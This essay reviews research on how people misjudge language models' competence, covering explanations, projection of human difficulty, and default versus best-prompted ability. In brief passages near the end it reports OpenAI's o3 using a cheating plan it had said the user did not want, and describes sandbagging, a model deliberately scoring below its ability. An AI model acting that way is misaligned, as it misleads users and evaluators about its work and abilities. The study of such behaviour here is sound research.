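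For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would lead people to change it. According to its predictions, people had a 46% chance of revising their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

In one case, Llama 2 70B correctly answered that the philosopher David Hume based morality on sympathy. People who saw this answer became more confident that the model could tell who had done something clearly wrong, a person who stuck a knife in a man's heart or a father who took away his son's games for skipping school, but the model answered that question incorrectly.

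Because of such inferences, a more capable model can serve people worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic and get no wrong answers. If the same user assumes the second model can do all of mathematics, some of its answers will be wrong.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing eight models' results with estimates of what people expected. GPT-4 matched expectations best when mistakes mattered little, but came last when users needed to be 99% sure before relying on a model. The scores at the 99% setting ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, however, and depended almost entirely on the questions each model got wrong. This is better evidence that people trust wrong answers from weak and strong models alike than that strong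 models mislead them more.

People may also expect a machine that does one thing well to do other things well. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

### Long and fluent explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. Long explanations made people more confident in the answer than short ones did, and short ones made them more confident than a statement of the model's confidence level with no explanation.

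The extra length didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right one higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare statements. Guessing would give 50%, and using the models' internal probabilities would give about 75% to 78%. People responded to expressions of doubt, and their estimates were more accurate when the wording matched the model's internal probability.

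The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to better answers would seem overconfident on these questions. But that doesn't explain why longer explanations made people more confident. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people treat explanations as "a general signal of competence" instead of judging each one on its content.

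Explanations vary in their effect. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek-R1, and half of the answers were wrong. The study had five groups of 25 people.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
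|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper's abstract states that written reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, correct or not. The figures support this only weakly. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it seems to have helped. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 points. Arguments for and against lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points, but with groups this small, that could also be chance.

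People's sense of being helped was a poor guide to whether they had judged an answer accurately. When they rated the full reasoning as helpful, they judged the answer to be correct 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgments were accurate.

Other experiments found no clear effect. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant built into a Reddit page. Adding a panel that explained the assistant's output did not reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who got either of two kinds of explanation were about as confident in their decisions as people who got none. A short panel beside a Reddit post is easy to ignore, whereas Steyvers and colleagues' participants had little else to judge by.

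### The illusion of explanatory depth

People make a related mistake when they overestimate their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 experiment in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this. Participants rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. After writing step-by-step explanations of how four of these things work, they rated their understanding lower than before.

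Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, one possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work together.

Someone who zips up a coat every morning may mistake that skill for the ability to explain how a zipper works. An observer who is impressed by a model's account of sunk costs makes the reverse mistake, assuming that the model will also apply the concept unprompted. Asking the person to explain the zipper soon exposes the first mistake, but asking the model for another explanation doesn't expose the second, because the model already explains well.

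Psychologists disagree about why the ratings fall. The usual view is that people discover gaps in their knowledge of what they are explaining. But Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who tried to explain how a zipper works also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Trying to explain anything may make people more modest about their knowledge in general.

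The two mistakes may reinforce each other. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests that a model's fluent explanation can make readers overestimate their own understanding as well as the model's, because reading a fluent explanation can feel like understanding it. A manager who feels she now understands sunk costs may then be less inclined to check how the model applied the idea.

### When explaining requires use

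A model can repeat a definition from memory, but many explanations require it to use the concept. A model explaining why a particular half-built canal should or shouldn't be finished, for example, has to separate the money already spent from the money that can still be saved.

Follow-up questions can be more demanding. Suppose the cinema refunds $6 of a $12 ticket to anyone who leaves a bad film early. Someone who has only memorized "ignore what you paid" may disregard the whole ticket price, while someone who understands sunk costs will see that $6 of it is no longer sunk, because staying means giving up the refund.

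Correcting an error can also require understanding. If a student claims that people should abandon any project that has gone over budget, a good teacher will point out that past overspending is no more a reason to stop than to continue.

Memorization becomes a less plausible explanation as right answers accumulate. Suppose, again only for illustration, that an incompetent system can answer half of all follow-up questions from memory, while a competent one answers 95% correctly. The chance of getting five right in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, for the first and 0.95⁵, or about 77%, for the second. Five right answers would raise the 52% from the earlier example to about 96%. This assumes that the questions are independent, so right answers to five standard textbook questions would be much weaker evidence.

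People who have questioned a model at length about unfamiliar cases have good reason to think it can use the concept. Explanations tied to a particular case may also be more useful to readers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question led people to change their decisions appropriately 12% more often.

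However, each follow-up question is also a cue. An interviewer who mentions the refund has already noticed the issue for the model, so even an excellent interview is little evidence of whether the model would raise it while polishing a memo. Every time OpenAI's o3 was asked whether a cheating plan was what the user wanted, it answered no, but it had used such a plan anyway. And a model can diagnose a problem correctly and still fail to fix it, as Chacón Sartori's models did.

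### One missed question

More than a quarter of the people in Rapidata's poll got the car wash question wrong, even though they presumably understood cars. So a model that recommends walking to the car wash hasn't shown that it understands nothing. Some people draw that conclusion because they assume that anyone who understood cars would get the question right.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if everyone had answered correctly, because the same model may get the question right on another run and may rarely miss other kinds of hidden constraint.

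The same mistake can be strong evidence of incompetence in a person and much weaker evidence in a machine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of competent people and 60% of incompetent people would miss an easy question, compared with 40% of competent machines and 80% of incompetent ones. If competence and incompetence start out equally likely, Bayes' rule puts the probability of competence after one miss at 3% for a person and 33% for a machine. An observer who applies human standards to a machine can therefore read far too much into a strange mistake.

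Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection, meaning that people expect AI to find the same things difficult as they do. In their model, the difficulty that someone expects a task to have for AI is

*λδ*ₕ + (1 − *λ*)*δ*ₐ

where *δ*ₕ is its difficulty for people, *δ*ₐ is its actual difficulty for AI, and *λ*, a number from 0 to 1, is the strength of the projection.

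To test this, they gave 414 school maths problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It solved 82%, while people solved 67%. How hard people found a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT solved it, but participants still expected it to do worse on problems people found hard. They lost more confidence when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one. Projection can therefore make people overrate a model after an impressive success and underrate it after a silly mistake.

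Experience didn't eliminate the habit. In another experiment, 117 people chose between AI and human workers for 60 problems and saw the result each time. The human workers did better on the easy problems (78% vs. 66%), and AI did better on the hard ones (66% vs. 23%), so the best policy was to use AI only for the hard problems. But 34% of participants ended up choosing AI for everything when it had a name and a humanlike manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box.

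Dreyfuss and Raux also showed parents useless answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot. If someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is as useless as advice on baby food, but the mistake is easier to understand. Of the parents who saw understandable mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot instead of parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw stranger ones, even though other parents had rated both sets equally useless.

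A newer experiment found little sign of projection. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it and earn a reward. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five, but did not differ significantly between errors on simple diagrams ($0.23) and errors on complex ones ($0.25). Participants had seen a summary of the results, which may have given them less reason to guess from task difficulty.

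Expert opinion also changes with the latest striking result. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that researchers at Apple described reasoning models as an "illusion of thinking" because their accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Soon afterwards, such models performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both results can be right, because a model may be excellent at one kind of problem and unreliable at another.

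### What a model can do and what it does by default

A weak prompt can also make a model seem to lack an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the question's wording. It adds that comparisons of people and models can be uneven, since people often get instructions and practice trials while models get neither.

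Let *a*(*p*) be a model's success rate on a task with prompt *p*, and let *w*(*p*) be the share of users' requests that take this form. Its default ability *D* and its best-prompted ability *B* are then

*D* = Σ *w*(*p*)*a*(*p*)  and  *B* = max *a*(*p*)

where the maximum covers every prompt that doesn't give away the answer. *B* is never smaller than *D* and can be much larger. Asking for secure code, for example, nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate. Nobody can try every prompt, so the best result found so far is only a lower bound on *B*. One failed prompt says even less about it.

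Forecasters who want to know when AI will first be able to do something should look mainly at how well it does with the best prompts, because special prompting can later become unnecessary. Users once had to ask models to think step by step, but developers now train reasoning models to do so unasked. Newer models don't always have better default ability, though. GPT-5 was worse than the older o1-preview at predicting what Mary would do with the mouldy crisps. Forecasters who want to know how much AI will change ordinary work also have to consider how it responds to ordinary prompts.

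What a model can do with the best prompt matters most when assessing the risk of misuse, because an attacker can try many prompts and may need only one to work. A safety test that relied on one plain prompt could easily miss the danger, so evaluators need to search for effective prompts at least as hard as a determined attacker would.

Evaluators can't simply ask a model what it can do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models overestimated which tasks they could solve and remained overconfident after repeated failures. A model might also deliberately score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. But a model's ability when given the best prompts overstates the danger from people who can't write those prompts or tell which of many outputs would work.

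For someone relying on a model at work, what it does by default matters more. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively, because small changes in phrasing or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The user's skill also matters. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found signs of failure in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations, compared with 24% of the least skilled users'. The skilled users attempted harder tasks, and 59% of their failures were visible, compared with 12% of the novices'. If each failed conversation contained one failure, about 26% of the skilled users' conversations and 21% of the novices' would have contained a hidden one, so even skilled users would need to check answers that looked fine.

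A manager who wants a model to polish budget memos should therefore test it on her department's own memos, using the prompts her staff actually write, with no mention of sunk costs. If the model misses sunk-cost reasoning in the memos but finds it after a reminder, she can add the reminder to its standing instructions. She should then repeat the test with sound memos included, in case the model has started objecting to those too.
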